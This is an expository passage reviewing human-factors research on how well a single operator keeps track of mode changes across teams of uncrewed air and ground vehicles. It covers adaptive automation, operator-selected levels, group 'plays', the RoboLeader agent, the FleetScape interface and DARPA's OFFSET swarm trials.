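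Performance did not differ significantly between the groups. The experiment had so few people that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the performance rule. It also had no group with a fixed level, so it can't show that changes at arbitrary times are better than no changes.

The level changed significantly more often in the performance-based group, so the groups differed in both the number and timing of changes. Ruff and colleagues recommended a follow-up with a "yoked" design, in which each person in the time-based group would be paired with someone in the performance-based group and receive the same changes at the same moments. Both people's changes would then depend on the performance of the person in the performance-based group.

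The result is mildly discouraging for mode awareness because people under the performance rule had more changes to keep track of but did not do measurably better.

### Letting the operator choose the level

In another experiment, published in 2012, each participant used both adaptive and adaptable automation. In the adaptable trials, participants could change the image task's level of automation at any time by selecting it in a window. They did slightly better on a separate change-detection task than in the adaptive trials, but took slightly longer on the images.

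Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level may help keep people involved and alert to unexpected events. Slower performance on the image task fits their view that managing the level is extra work. Change detection does not test whether people knew the current level, although someone who has just set it is obviously more likely to know it.

Participants also chose different levels. Highly extraverted people tended to pick the highest, at which the software's answer took effect unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted people tended to pick the middle one, which required their consent. An operator taking over a control station from someone else could therefore inherit settings they would not have chosen and wrongly assume that the software will wait for approval.

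An operator who controls a robot's autonomy level also has to recognise when to change it. *An Exploratory Study on Human-Robot Interaction using Semantics-based Situational Awareness* (2025) found that indicators summarising a robot's situation reduced people's workload and shortened their reaction times when they switched its level.

The Air Force developed a broader form of adaptable control called Flexible Levels of Execution-Interface Technologies (FLEX-IT). It lets an operator move between flying an aircraft by hand and calling a "play", a spoken command that makes the software plan a series of automated tasks. Nineteen drone operators saw storyboards and a demonstration, and their ratings and comments were favourable. They found the automation intuitive to work with and the movement between control levels seamless.

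The researchers then extended the design to several aircraft and had pilots and video-game players comment on it while using it for 90 minutes each. Both groups thought it needed to be more flexible and easier to use. According to *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, participants who tried an interface with four control modes wanted to use several modes within one task. These studies collected opinions about the design, so they are weak evidence about whether operators would keep track of the modes during a mission.

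In one of the intermediate modes, the "noodle", a flexible line extends from the aircraft's symbol on the map, and the operator bends it with the stick and throttle to draw the path ahead. In a small experiment, people could usually draw a path in less than a minute. The researchers estimated that drawing the path took 90 per cent less attention than flying it by hand.

The same stick therefore steers the aircraft immediately in manual mode but only draws its future path in noodle mode. An operator who switches between aircraft in these two modes could easily make a mode error, even though they chose both modes themselves.

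### Robots that change their own behaviour

Goodrich and colleagues tested mode changes started by the robots. In their third experiment, 11 people each used three simulated robots to catch three opponents in a maze. Two robots had to be close to an opponent at the same time to catch it. At random intervals, a game of Tetris interrupted the chase, and people could neither see nor control the robots until the game ended.

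The researchers compared five setups.

| Setup | Commands available | What the robots did by themselves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Direct steering | Nothing |
| 2 | Included wandering and following an opponent | Freed themselves if they got stuck while following |
| 3 | As in setup 2 | Wandered if they had no command, followed any opponent they met while wandering, and freed themselves whenever they got stuck |
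| 4 | As in setup 2, plus moving the whole team | As in setup 3, but did not start wandering by themselves and stopped after a team move |
| 5 | As in setup 4 | As in setup 3, and chose a new behaviour after a team move |

Teams tended to finish sooner when both the operators and the robots could change the robots' behaviour. Counting both the chase and the interruptions, robots stayed in contact with opponents most in setups 3 and 5 and least in setup 1. The experiment had only 11 people and the setups differed in several ways, so it can't show how much each automatic behaviour helped.

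In setup 2, people set all the robots wandering, watched for an opponent, and told a nearby robot to follow it. In setup 3, they waited until a robot started following an opponent by itself, then guided another robot over to help. They had to keep track of these automatic mode changes, but could also use them to know where to look.

The experiment did not test whether people knew each robot's mode after an interruption, but getting it wrong would probably have done little harm. If someone thought a robot was wandering when it was following an opponent, the robot would still be doing something useful. In the flooded valley, by contrast, an operator who doesn't know that Aircraft 2 has switched to self-routing may let it fly into the helicopter's airspace.

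An automatic mode change that frees a stuck robot is also safer because it can be temporary. A robot that got stuck on its way to a destination freed itself and then continued, so an operator who missed the change would be wrong about its behaviour only briefly. If a ground vehicle drops to manual and stays there, an operator who misses the change will be wrong about its mode until they check the vehicle.

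Goodrich and colleagues caution that a system may change behaviour when it shouldn't, which could cancel the benefit. Their robots' following behaviour, for example, was very sensitive to sonar faults.

### How quickly the extra changes add up

In *Teaming With Technology*, Johnson (2025) combined studies from 2000 to 2025 in settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But in the Air Force experiments, the rule changed the automation level of only one task, so operators had only one changing level to follow.

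In the earlier calculation of unseen mode changes, an operator had a 47 per cent chance of being up to date on all six vehicles. If each vehicle had its own rule and changed mode 4.2 times in 15 minutes, as the image task did under Miller's equal-weight rule, that chance could fall to 12 per cent by the same calculation.

A rule based on the operator's performance might instead change all six vehicles together, since the same person operates them all. The chance would then be about 50 per cent, but the errors would occur together, probably while the operator was already struggling.

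Rules based on bodily signals could cause even more changes. *Operator state monitoring and the next generation of adaptive automation* (Vogl, 2026) describes an earlier comparison in which heart-rate triggers moved tasks between person and machine more often than performance triggers did. Vogl argues that unnecessary changes can give operators more to monitor, and that a system should sometimes make no change even when it detects a problem.

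An operator's workload may also stay high for a while after their task gets easier. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, 34 people monitored simulated drone swarms of varying sizes. When a swarm became slightly smaller, their perceived workload stayed high. A rule that measures workload soon after an operator's task is reduced might therefore trigger another change that the operator doesn't need.

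### Asking the operator first

A system can also decide when to change the mode but wait for the operator's consent. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 US Army aviators who did four tasks at once in a simulator. Software estimated their workload and handed tasks to the automation, either with their consent or without it. In half of the sessions, the display also showed the automation's state and the reasons for its actions.

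Voluntary handovers strongly helped the aviators maintain their understanding of the situation as control changed. They also helped the aviators judge how much to trust the automation, and reduced unnecessary checking of automated tasks. The more informative display increased workload and made people worse at monitoring the system. The best combination was a voluntary handover with the simpler display, and the worst was a forced handover with the more informative one.

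These results probably apply only partly to a team of vehicles. An aviator who has just agreed to a handover already knows about it, so an explanation may mostly be extra reading, but an operator who is looking elsewhere when a vehicle changes mode may have no other way to find out. The scores also measured general awareness, so they don't show how well the aviators knew the automation's state.

Asking for consent also takes more of the operator's time as the team grows. If six vehicles each proposed 4.2 changes in 15 minutes, the operator would receive a request about every 36 seconds. Some changes, such as returning to base on a low battery, can't wait for an answer.

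Recent work on supervising several vehicles has not settled how to balance these drawbacks. *FleetScape* (2026), which presents a mixed-reality interface for drone fleets, describes control transitions as among the most mentally demanding events in supervisory control, with mode error as one of the main risks. *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) has a robot learn when to ask the operator to intervene, but leaves to future work the case where several robots need one operator's attention at once.

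## Teams of unlike vehicles in experiments and field trials

A mode change that the operator misses does more harm on some vehicles than on others. An aircraft flying the wrong way at 25 metres per second is 1.5 kilometres off course after a minute, while a ground vehicle at 2 metres per second is only 120 metres off. The aircraft also burns fuel while it waits for the operator, whereas the ground vehicle can stop and wait with almost no drawback. Researchers have tested mixed teams in simulators since the 2000s, and a US military programme has put one person in charge of more than 100 air and ground robots in the field.

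### What the type of vehicle changes

An operator can allow for speed by checking fast vehicles more often, but not in direct proportion to their speed. Suppose the operator has time for a fixed number of checks per hour, and the aircraft and the ground vehicle change mode rarely and equally often. Doubling the checks on one vehicle halves the average distance it travels in a mode the operator doesn't know about. The total distance for both vehicles is smallest when the operator checks each in proportion to the square root of its speed, which means checking the aircraft about 3.5 times as often as the ground vehicle. This total is 24 per cent lower than with equal checks. Checking the aircraft 12.5 times as often, in proportion to its speed, would give the same total as equal checks, because the ground vehicle would go unchecked for so long.

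When a ground vehicle drops to manual and stops, the harm is the delay to its supplies, which distance measures poorly. A designer would need a separate estimate of harm for each vehicle in each mode.

Vehicles also differ in how long they can run alone. Nehme and Cummings (2007), in *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, ran a computer simulation of an operator with three vehicles. They assumed a neglect time of 60 seconds for an aircraft taking pictures and 120 seconds for one relaying communications. They assumed 30 seconds for a boat taking pictures, because an enemy might spot it more easily. Interactions took 10 seconds on average. The last column below applies the attention-demand formula from the fan-out model to these figures and leaves out the time needed to switch between vehicles.

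| Team | Average neglect time | Share of the operator's time |
|---|---|---|
| Three aircraft taking pictures | 60 s | 43% |
| Two aircraft taking pictures, one boat | 50 s | 54% |
| Two aircraft taking pictures, one relay aircraft | 80 s | 36% |
| One aircraft taking pictures, one boat, one relay aircraft | 70 s | 47% |

The team of three different vehicles has a longer average neglect time than the team of identical aircraft, but it takes up more of the operator's time because the boat needs more extra visits than the relay aircraft saves. A designer who relies on average neglect time can therefore underestimate the operator's workload when the vehicles are unlike.

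In the simulation, performance depended closely on how busy the operator was. Some mixed teams did better than the team of identical vehicles, provided they left the operator less busy and the operator divided attention suitably. No people took part, so the results depend on the model's assumptions. To account for the operator's awareness, Nehme and Cummings assumed that an operator who was too busy or too idle would return to a vehicle late, by up to a quarter of its neglect time, or 7.5 seconds for the boat and 30 seconds for the relay aircraft. They reasoned that people visit a vehicle with a long neglect time less often and so overlook it more easily.

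The same command can also mean different things on different vehicles. *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme, 2009) describes a simulation used for an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When a vehicle reached an area of interest, an alert flashed and the operator could click a button marked "engage". For a high-altitude aircraft, the click identified the target and completed the task immediately. For a medium-altitude aircraft or an underwater vehicle, it opened a camera view and began a search that took about 25 seconds. An operator who forgot which type of vehicle had triggered the alert would misjudge how long the other vehicles had to wait.

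In the flooded valley, the mode label "manual" means that an aircraft circles and the ground vehicle stops. If a display shows only the label, the operator has to remember the difference.

### The MIT experiment with five vehicles

In *The Impact of Heterogeneity on Operator Performance in Future Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (2008), Nehme, Mekdeci and colleagues modeled one operator supervising unlike vehicles and checked the model against an experiment. Nehme's 2009 thesis describes an online experiment in which 74 people each supervised five simulated vehicles for ten minutes, after about ten minutes of practice. They sent vehicles to areas of interest, steered them around threats and searched camera images for objects such as cars and swimming pools.

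| Team | People | Vehicles | Average time per search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 26 | Five medium-altitude aircraft | 24.3 s |
| Two types | 25 | Three medium-altitude aircraft, two underwater vehicles | 24.4 s |
| Three types | 23 | Two medium-altitude aircraft, two underwater vehicles, one high-altitude aircraft | 27.6 s |

People with only one type of vehicle were the busiest. They scored significantly lower than people with two types, and their vehicles waited longer for searches than those in the team with three types. People with three types scored slightly but not significantly lower than people with two.

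The results do not show that mixing vehicles helps, because each step towards a more mixed team also slowed the pace of work. The underwater vehicles were slow and so reached fewer targets, and the high-altitude aircraft needed only a click. Operators were busy 63.9 per cent of the time with two types of vehicle and 53.7 per cent with three, not counting time spent just watching. A fair test would have changed only the mixture and kept the pace the same.

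Nehme did this in simulation and found that differing interaction times could lengthen the waits even when the operator's total load stayed the same. For example, if every interaction takes 20 seconds, a vehicle that needs attention at a random moment while the operator is busy waits an average of 10 seconds for the current interaction to end. If half the interactions take 5 seconds and half take 35, the average length is still 20 seconds, but seven in eight of these requests arrive during a long interaction, and the average wait for the current interaction to end rises to 15.6 seconds. A mode change that lengthens the interactions with one vehicle can delay the others in the same way.

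Nehme also tried to use data from the team with two types of vehicle to predict the results for two other teams. The predictions for the uniform team were good. For the team with three types, the model underestimated how busy people would be and overestimated their scores. They spent about 13 per cent longer on each search than the model assumed, perhaps because the pace was slower. They also tended to put searches ahead of choosing new destinations, since the high-altitude aircraft's targets left fewer destinations for the other vehicles. The model's prediction of waiting time was accurate only because these two errors cancelled out.

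So replacing one vehicle with another type changed how people handled the rest of the team, much as the automation level of one task affected performance on other tasks in the Air Force experiments.

The experiment recorded scores, waiting times and busy time, but not what people knew about each vehicle. Nehme's model includes lost awareness as a delay that depends on how busy the operator is, but it applies the same curve to every vehicle, so it can't represent an operator who has kept track of the aircraft but forgotten about the underwater vehicles.

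### Replanning a mixed team

*The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (2011), by Cummings, How and colleagues, describes another MIT simulation, in which unlike vehicles searched for moving targets, tracked them and attacked hostile ones. The operator decided which tasks belonged in the plan, and software divided them among the vehicles. Each vehicle bid for the tasks it could do best, and each task went to the highest bidder.

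One vehicle could combine several levels of automation. An armed aircraft needed the operator's approval to release a weapon but decided by itself when to refuel, and might refuel early if that let it do more later. Vehicles could also swap tasks without waiting for the operator. An idle vehicle either stayed near its last task or went searching, depending on a setting the operator had chosen for that vehicle before the mission. The operator had to remember the setting to predict what the vehicle would do.

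Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, used this kind of simulation to compare three rates at which the software prompted the operator to consider a new plan. Clare (2010), in *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, adds that operators could accept, reject or try to modify each plan, and could ask for a new one at any time.

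Rapid replanning could raise workload, measured as the percentage of time people were busy, and this led to poorer overall performance. The software's prompts to replan were one cause, but some people also made more work for themselves by ignoring the prompts and asking for new plans at other times, which kept the vehicles from doing as much as they could. The people researchers called "Consenters", who mostly went along with the prompts, performed better with less work. People with video game experience tended to cooperate more with the software.

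A new plan can give several vehicles new jobs at once, so an operator who replans often has more to relearn. This relearning could have contributed to the poor results, but the researchers measured performance and workload, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the time spent comparing plans. Comments collected after the trials bear more directly on awareness. The planner frustrated about 35 per cent of participants, and participants said they didn't always understand what it was doing. One complained that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

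In *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010), operators could set how often they were prompted to replan. Most changed the rate, and they favoured particular intervals whatever rate they had started with. With more replanning, the team destroyed more targets but tracked targets less well. Slower prompting is therefore not always better, and the best rate depends on the purpose of the mission.

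Clare then had 30 people try a planner whose priorities they could change during the mission. When they could choose several priorities at once, they changed them less often, had better situation awareness and rated their own performance higher, although the team did not perform significantly better. When they could choose only one, they did better at that goal, such as finding new targets, but broke some rules of engagement, for example by destroying a target without permission.

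A planner's priority setting works much like a mode for the whole team, because changing it can change what every vehicle does next. One setting is easier for the operator to remember than one per vehicle. But the same setting might send a fast aircraft off to search while a boat carries on as before, so the operator can't tell from the setting alone what each vehicle will do.

Cummings, How and colleagues found that human guidance in planning improved the team's performance by up to 50 per cent, though not significantly on tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

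### Is a drone harder to monitor than a ground vehicle?

If operators find one type of vehicle harder to follow, a mixed team could leave them less aware of that type. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, compared a simulated drone with a simulated ground vehicle at Cranfield University in Britain. Eighteen students and research staff monitored each vehicle as it ran by itself for about ten seconds, and then up to three others approached it. Participants then reported how many had approached, from where and in what order. They watched camera views, wore a vest that vibrated to show the direction of each hazard, or did both.

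After each trial, participants rated their situation awareness and workload on standard questionnaires. The table gives the average ratings.

| Information | Awareness, ground vehicle | Awareness, drone | Workload, ground vehicle | Workload, drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras only | 21.3 | 16.0 | 4.7 | 5.4 |
| Vest only | 23.7 | 21.5 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| Both | 25.5 | 21.5 | 4.8 | 5.8 |

Awareness was significantly lower and workload significantly higher with the drone. The vest, with or without the cameras, raised awareness compared with the cameras alone. It did not significantly affect workload.

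The awareness score adds participants' ratings of how well they understood the situation and how much attention they gave it or had to spare, then subtracts their ratings of how demanding it was. With cameras only, the drone's score was 5.3 points lower. Higher demand ratings lowered it by 5.6 points and poorer understanding ratings by 2.1, while higher attention ratings raised it by 2.4. Most of the drop therefore came from participants finding the drone's surroundings more demanding, rather than from feeling they understood them less. Wang and colleagues analysed these self-ratings, not the accuracy of what participants reported about the hazards.

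The drone's surroundings were more complicated than the ground vehicle's. Hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights, compared with eight positions around the ground vehicle, and the vest used a more complex code to show height. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effects of these differences from the effect of vehicle type. A drone in an empty sky might be easier to monitor than a car in traffic.

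Participants also watched only one vehicle at a time. They never had to switch between the drone and the ground vehicle, remember one while looking at the other, or notice a change of mode. The study supports giving operators extra help with vehicles that move in three dimensions among many hazards, but it doesn't show how supervising both types at once affects one person's awareness.

### A hundred robots in the field

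The largest trials took place outside the laboratory. OFFSET was a US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) programme to develop large swarms of air and ground robots for use in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023), Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, and colleagues reported on one team's final exercise and concluded that one person can supervise a swarm of that size.

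The person in charge, called the swarm commander, directed the robots as a group rather than driving them. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander chose a "play" for the robots to carry out and could make small adjustments to it, like a quarterback in American football. Group commands let one person direct so many robots. Checking 100 robots one by one, at 30 seconds each, would take 50 minutes. If each robot changed mode once every ten minutes on average, one of the 100 would change mode about every six seconds.

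Commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes in each exercise, according to Oregon State University. In the final exercise they also wore physiological sensors, and an algorithm used the readings to estimate overall workload from five components. The estimate often rose above the researchers' threshold for overload. The Engineer's *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person* quotes Adams as saying that this lasted "just for a few minutes at a time", and that the commander still completed the missions, often in challenging temperatures and wind.

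Adding the sensors was useful because a three-minute overload could begin and end between two ratings. But workload is a poor guide to mode awareness, because a commander who has not noticed that ten robots are stuck may feel less busy than one who is trying to free them.

Mission success is not much better as a guide to what the operator knew. A swarm with robots to spare can lose several without failing, so a commander could complete a mission while being wrong about many of them. With the three vehicles in the flooded valley, one unnoticed mode change could leave the supplies undelivered. The field exercise is strong evidence that one trained person can direct a large mixed swarm through a mission, but only weak evidence of what that person knew about each robot.

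*Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes the CCAST team's fleet, which had 44 ground robots and 139 aircraft by the final exercise. The team had designed its system for up to 250 vehicles. Vehicles could block one another on the ground and in the air, or be unable to find a clear path, so a commander who knows which play is running may not know which robots are carrying it out. A researcher could test this by periodically asking the commander which groups had robots that were blocked, returning or waiting.

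Saying that one person controlled a swarm can also leave out a lot of help. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), also from the OFFSET programme, describes a human team with five roles. The commander planned the mission, and a separate operator commanded the swarm. The team also had a swarm health engineer, a field operations officer who handled logistics and safety, and support staff who deployed and maintained the robots. When a colleague looks after the robots' condition, the operator has less to keep track of. A ratio of one operator to 100 robots therefore means little without a list of who else was watching the robots and what they told the operator.

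### The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator

The US Department of War wants companies to supply software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet across different domains, such as air and sea, and that is not tied to any one make of vehicle. It launched the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Challenge on 13 January 2026 and announced on 19 November that the programme had advanced, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026).

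| | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| What has happened | The department brought companies together to develop and demonstrate software, and evaluated how well it could scale up and work with different vehicles |
| What officials say it will do | Reduce operators' workload, speed up their responses and give commanders more options |
| What the department has still to publish | The results of the Challenge, which it promises to release when the Challenge ends |

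The announcement gives no figures for how many vehicles one person controlled, how busy that person was or how many mistakes they made. The claim about workload is therefore a goal, not yet a published finding. The department also wants operators to be able to "understand" the vehicles as well as give them tasks, which bears directly on mode awareness.

Software that works with any vehicle could replace several manufacturers' vocabularies with one set of commands. But "hold" might make a small aircraft circle, a boat drift and a ground vehicle stop. A status line such as "hold: circling, 12 minutes of fuel" would keep the common command and show what it meant for that vehicle.

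## Designs that leave the operator fewer modes to track

A clearer status line makes each vehicle's mode easier to read, but it doesn't reduce the number of modes the operator must track. Designers can try to reduce that number by having the operator steer only one vehicle at a time or command vehicles in groups, by putting a software agent in charge of the vehicles, or by sharing them among several operators. All of these designs leave the operator fewer modes to track, but they also add other things to track, such as which vehicles still belong to a group.

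### One vehicle under manual control at a time

If only one vehicle can be in manual mode at a time, the operator who is steering it knows that none of the others are in manual. In the flooded valley, the ground vehicle could then not switch to manual while the operator was busy with another vehicle. It would need another response to a blocked path, such as stopping and calling for help.

The *FleetScape* interface lets the pilot steer only the drone they have selected, while the others carry on by themselves. The pilot wears a mixed-reality headset that shows a three-dimensional model of a city centre with miniature drones flying around it, along with a flat map and a text list of each drone's status. A drone can inspect buildings automatically, follow waypoints the pilot has placed, or fly under manual control. A yellow marker on the model and the map shows which drone the pilot is flying,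 and the status list labels it "Manual".

Even with the limit, several drones can need the pilot at once. A drone that loses its satellite signal halts its inspection and waits for help. The researchers expected 0.4 signal failures per drone in a seven-minute session, and in early trials each spell of manual control took about 38 seconds. At those rates, rescuing every stalled drone would take up 18 per cent of a session with five drones, 36 per cent with ten and 54 per cent with 15. The pilot can rescue only one drone at a time, so they have to keep track of which others are waiting.

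Six experienced drone pilots, five of them licensed, tried the interface in a simulator. Each flew three sessions, with 5, 10 and 15 drones, in an order that varied between pilots. They had to keep the drones safe and inspect as much of five buildings as they could. Three times per session, the researchers paused the simulation, hid the interface and asked questions. Some were about the mission, such as which building the drones would finish next. Others were about how many drones were no longer working automatically, why they had stopped doing so, and how many were likely to stop within a minute. A score of 1 meant every answer was right.

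| Average result | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many drones had stopped | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Why they had stopped | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| How many would soon stop | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| All questions about drones | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| All questions about the mission | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload rating, out of 10 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Waypoints inspected per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

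The researchers concluded that pilots could supervise five to ten drones while maintaining situation awareness. The scores support this for the mission as a whole but not for individual drones, where nearly all of the loss of awareness came between five and ten drones. The researchers suggest that pilots reached their limit for monitoring drone status somewhere in that range. The limit can't be located more exactly because the experiment had only six pilots, and their scores varied widely in the larger fleets.

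The drop in waypoints per drone is weaker evidence of overload than it looks, because some of it was unavoidable. The buildings had only 532 waypoints, and 15 drones working at the ten-drone rate would have needed 573.

With five drones, pilots intervened by hand more than they did with 15, and one described rerouting drones to finish the smaller buildings first. With 15, they relied more on the automation and mostly reacted to alerts. One pilot described repeatedly running through the same mental checklist, from the spread of the drones to their batteries. Most of the professionals thought five drones was realistic for actual flights, though some pilots preferred ten and some amateurs preferred 15.

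The researchers did not measure mode confusion, because they never asked the pilots which mode each drone was in. Their questions about stopped drones come closest, since a pilot who doesn't know that a drone has halted will expect it to keep inspecting. The only confusion they report about what the drones were doing came from the display, where one pilot mixed up the planned waypoints with the points that showed scanned surfaces. They also say that the interface made changes of control mode clearer, but they base this on pilots' comments. No pilot flew without the one-drone limit, so the experiment can't show whether the limit itself helped.

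The pilot could also miss one mode change. When a drone finishes the waypoints the pilot has placed, it returns to automatic inspection at the nearest surface, but the interface shows its progress along those waypoints only while that drone is selected. A pilot who has rerouted three drones must therefore select each one to check its progress, or remember roughly when it will finish.

Signal failures rose in proportion to the number of drones, so the larger fleets had more emergencies as well as more drones to watch, and the emergencies may be the main problem. Saephan and Sadler (2025), in *A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations*, report that pilots' workload and situation awareness are generally sensitive to the number of aircraft, but that a NASA working group has suggested the real cause is the number of exceptions that need a person. If the working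 group is right, pilots might manage ten reliable drones more easily than five unreliable ones. An experiment could test this by keeping the total number of failures the same for every fleet size.

According to Aerospace America, operators in another study also said that monitoring ten vehicles would significantly diminish their attention. Researchers from NASA and the Florida Institute of Technology had shown them only static mock-ups of a control station, so the finding reflects the operators' opinions rather than their performance while flying.

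### Commanding groups through plays

The OFFSET commander directed a swarm through plays, each of which starts a series of automated tasks, but the field exercise did not compare plays with other kinds of control. *Multi-Operator Multi-UAV (MOMU) Control* (Fern, Draper and colleagues, 2018), by researchers from NASA, the US Air Force, the Israeli defence ministry and other organisations, made that comparison in a simulator.

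In their simulation, a play set both the flight path and the camera of every aircraft assigned to it. "Surveillance" made aircraft circle and watch a chosen place, and "Route Recon" made them fly along a road and film it. "Prosecute Target" locked their cameras on a target and prepared a laser and a weapon, which the operator still had to fire. An operator with three aircraft on Surveillance and two on Route Recon can remember two plays and which aircraft are on each, instead of five flight paths and five cameras.

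Six pairs of young men, all regular video game players, shared either three or five aircraft. One partner watched a building exit in a city, and the other watched a suburban road. Their tasks, in order of priority, were to fire on armed vehicles, track military vehicles, mark civilian ones and answer chat messages. Each pair worked with manual control, with plays, and with a set of camera tools, one of which linked several cameras so that they all pointed at the same place.

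| Average result | Manual | Camera tools | Plays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armed vehicles correctly fired on | 56% | 32% | 60% |
| Time to fire in the city | 64.5 s | 32.2 s | 33.1 s |
| Civilian vehicles marked | 58% | 60% | 66% |
| Chat messages answered | 64% | 54% | 55% |
| Time to answer a message | 28.4 s | 32.1 s | 23.6 s |
| Overall score, weighted by priority | 62% | 48% | 66% |

Plays nearly halved the time to fire in the city and helped people mark more civilian vehicles. The overall score was not significantly higher with plays than with manual control, but it did not include speed, one of the main benefits of plays. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between the three conditions.

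People answered chat messages faster with plays than under manual control, but they answered fewer of them, by less than one message per mission. Fern and colleagues describe this drop as tunnelling, in which people concentrate on one part of the work and neglect the rest, and say more practice might reduce it. Even though the difference was small, tunnelling is worrying in a design that relies on people to notice when an aircraft has stopped following its play.

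The study did not test whether people knew what each aircraft was doing. Some chat messages asked how many aircraft the person was controlling, which is a small part of that knowledge, but others asked about things like the number of targets tracked. People answered the messages no more accurately under manual control than with plays.

An aid can add modes of its own. With the camera tools, someone who forgets that two cameras are linked will move both when they mean to move one. Fern and colleagues don't attribute the tools' poor results to this mistake, though. They think people did badly because it was less obvious when to use the tools than when to use the plays. They also caution that the plays helped because they closely matched the tasks, and that a small set of plays may not suit a mission whose tasks keep changing.

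### When one vehicle leaves the group

A play's name describes what the operator asked the group to do, but one vehicle may have stopped doing it. Suppose six aircraft are on a play called "search valley" and one heads home with a low battery. The play is still running, so the label on the screen may not change. An operator who reads "search valley" will believe that all six are searching and that the missing aircraft's part of the valley is still covered.

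A label that is usually right about each aircraft can still often be wrong about the group as a whole. Suppose each of the six aircraft leaves its play once an hour on average, independently of the others, and doesn't rejoin. Ten minutes after the operator calls the play, any particular aircraft has an 85 per cent chance of still being on it, but the chance that all six are is only 37 per cent. The operator may have found the label right nearly every time they checked an aircraft, and so have little reason to check the others.

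The missing aircraft can also cause a mode error later. If the operator orders the group to climb, the returning aircraft might climb too and use up the battery it needs to get home, or it might stay at a height the operator thinks is clear. The designer has to choose one of these behaviors, and the operator has to remember which.

A better label would be "search valley: 5 of 6, Aircraft 4 returning", which tells the operator about the exception without listing all six modes. In *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface*, Frost, Ruff and Behymer evaluated a display that summarised tasks for a team of operators and similarly found that important details about the vehicles needed to be available at its higher level.

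Two of the pilots who tried FleetScape asked for a way to group drones, such as all those at the same building. The researchers liked the idea but warned that it would be difficult to group drones without accounting for each one's state. Strategy games let players command units in groups, but a drone can do more by itself than a typical game unit, and the pilot can control it in more detail.

### Putting a software agent in charge

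With plays, the operator still decides which command to give and when. A software agent can take over some of those decisions. The US Army Research Laboratory developed an agent called RoboLeader so that an operator could deal with the agent instead of each robot. *The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) tested how much of the work RoboLeader should do.

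Thirty people each commanded a simulated convoy of an uncrewed aircraft, an uncrewed ground vehicle and their own crewed vehicle. They had to keep the vehicles the right distance apart and change the route when they met a hazard or received an intelligence report. At the same time, they watched camera views all around their own vehicle for armed people and vehicles. Each person completed one mission at each of three levels of automation.

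| | Manual | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who keeps the vehicles apart | Operator | RoboLeader | RoboLeader |
| Who changes the route | Operator | Operator | RoboLeader, with the operator's approval |
| Threats detected | 54.6% | 65.3% | 63.5% |
| Situation awareness questions answered correctly | 70.7% | 76.0% | 76.7% |
| Workload rating, out of 100 | 69.1 | 55.2 | 47.5 |
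| Share of the mission spent looking at the map | 37.4% | 19.0% | 18.3% |

People detected significantly more threats with RoboLeader than without it, and most of that gain came from handing over the spacing of the vehicles. Their workload fell significantly with that change and again when they also handed over route planning, which made the work feel easier but did not help them find more threats. Situation awareness did not change significantly.

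People who scored well on a test of spatial orientation detected the most threats at the semi-autonomous level and fewer at the fully autonomous level, while those who scored poorly improved slightly with each increase in automation. Wright and colleagues suggest that the high scorers became complacent or disengaged when they had less to do. The result needs to be replicated because each half of the sample had only 15 people, but it is a reason not to give an agent every job it can do.

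Eye tracking showed that people without RoboLeader spent over a third of the mission looking at the map, partly because they needed it to space the vehicles. With RoboLeader, they spent about half as long on the map and more time on the camera views, especially the one straight ahead. The design was meant to shift attention this way, but looking at the map less also gave people fewer chances to notice that a vehicle had stopped or gone the wrong way.

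The operator also has to know which mode the agent is in. At the semi-autonomous level, an operator who thinks RoboLeader also plans routes will wait for a suggestion that never comes while the convoy continues towards a blocked road. This mistake was unlikely in the experiment because the level stayed the same throughout each mission. The paper does not report whether participants knew which tasks RoboLeader was doing.

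The operator may also have to work out why a vehicle is behaving as it is. If an agent pauses the ground vehicle to let another catch up, the paused vehicle looks the same as one that has broken down. The operator may undo the agent's work by restarting a paused vehicle, or leave a broken one where it is because they assume the agent paused it. A label such as "paused by agent for spacing" would let the operator tell the two apart.

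The convoy had only two uncrewed vehicles, so the experiment is a limited guide to what happens when an agent running a large team fails. An operator who has dealt only with the agent may not have checked some vehicles for a long time, and would have to learn every vehicle's mode just when the vehicles may need instructions. The agent could list the modes if it hands back control in an orderly way, but the control station would need to keep its own list in case the agent fails without warning.

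### Sharing the vehicles among several operators

A second operator can reduce the tracking task without any change to the vehicles. In the earlier calculation of unseen mode changes, one operator with twelve vehicles had a 4 per cent chance of being up to date on all of them. If two operators take six each, each has a 47 per cent chance of being up to date on their own six just after a check, and the chance that both are up to date is 22 per cent.

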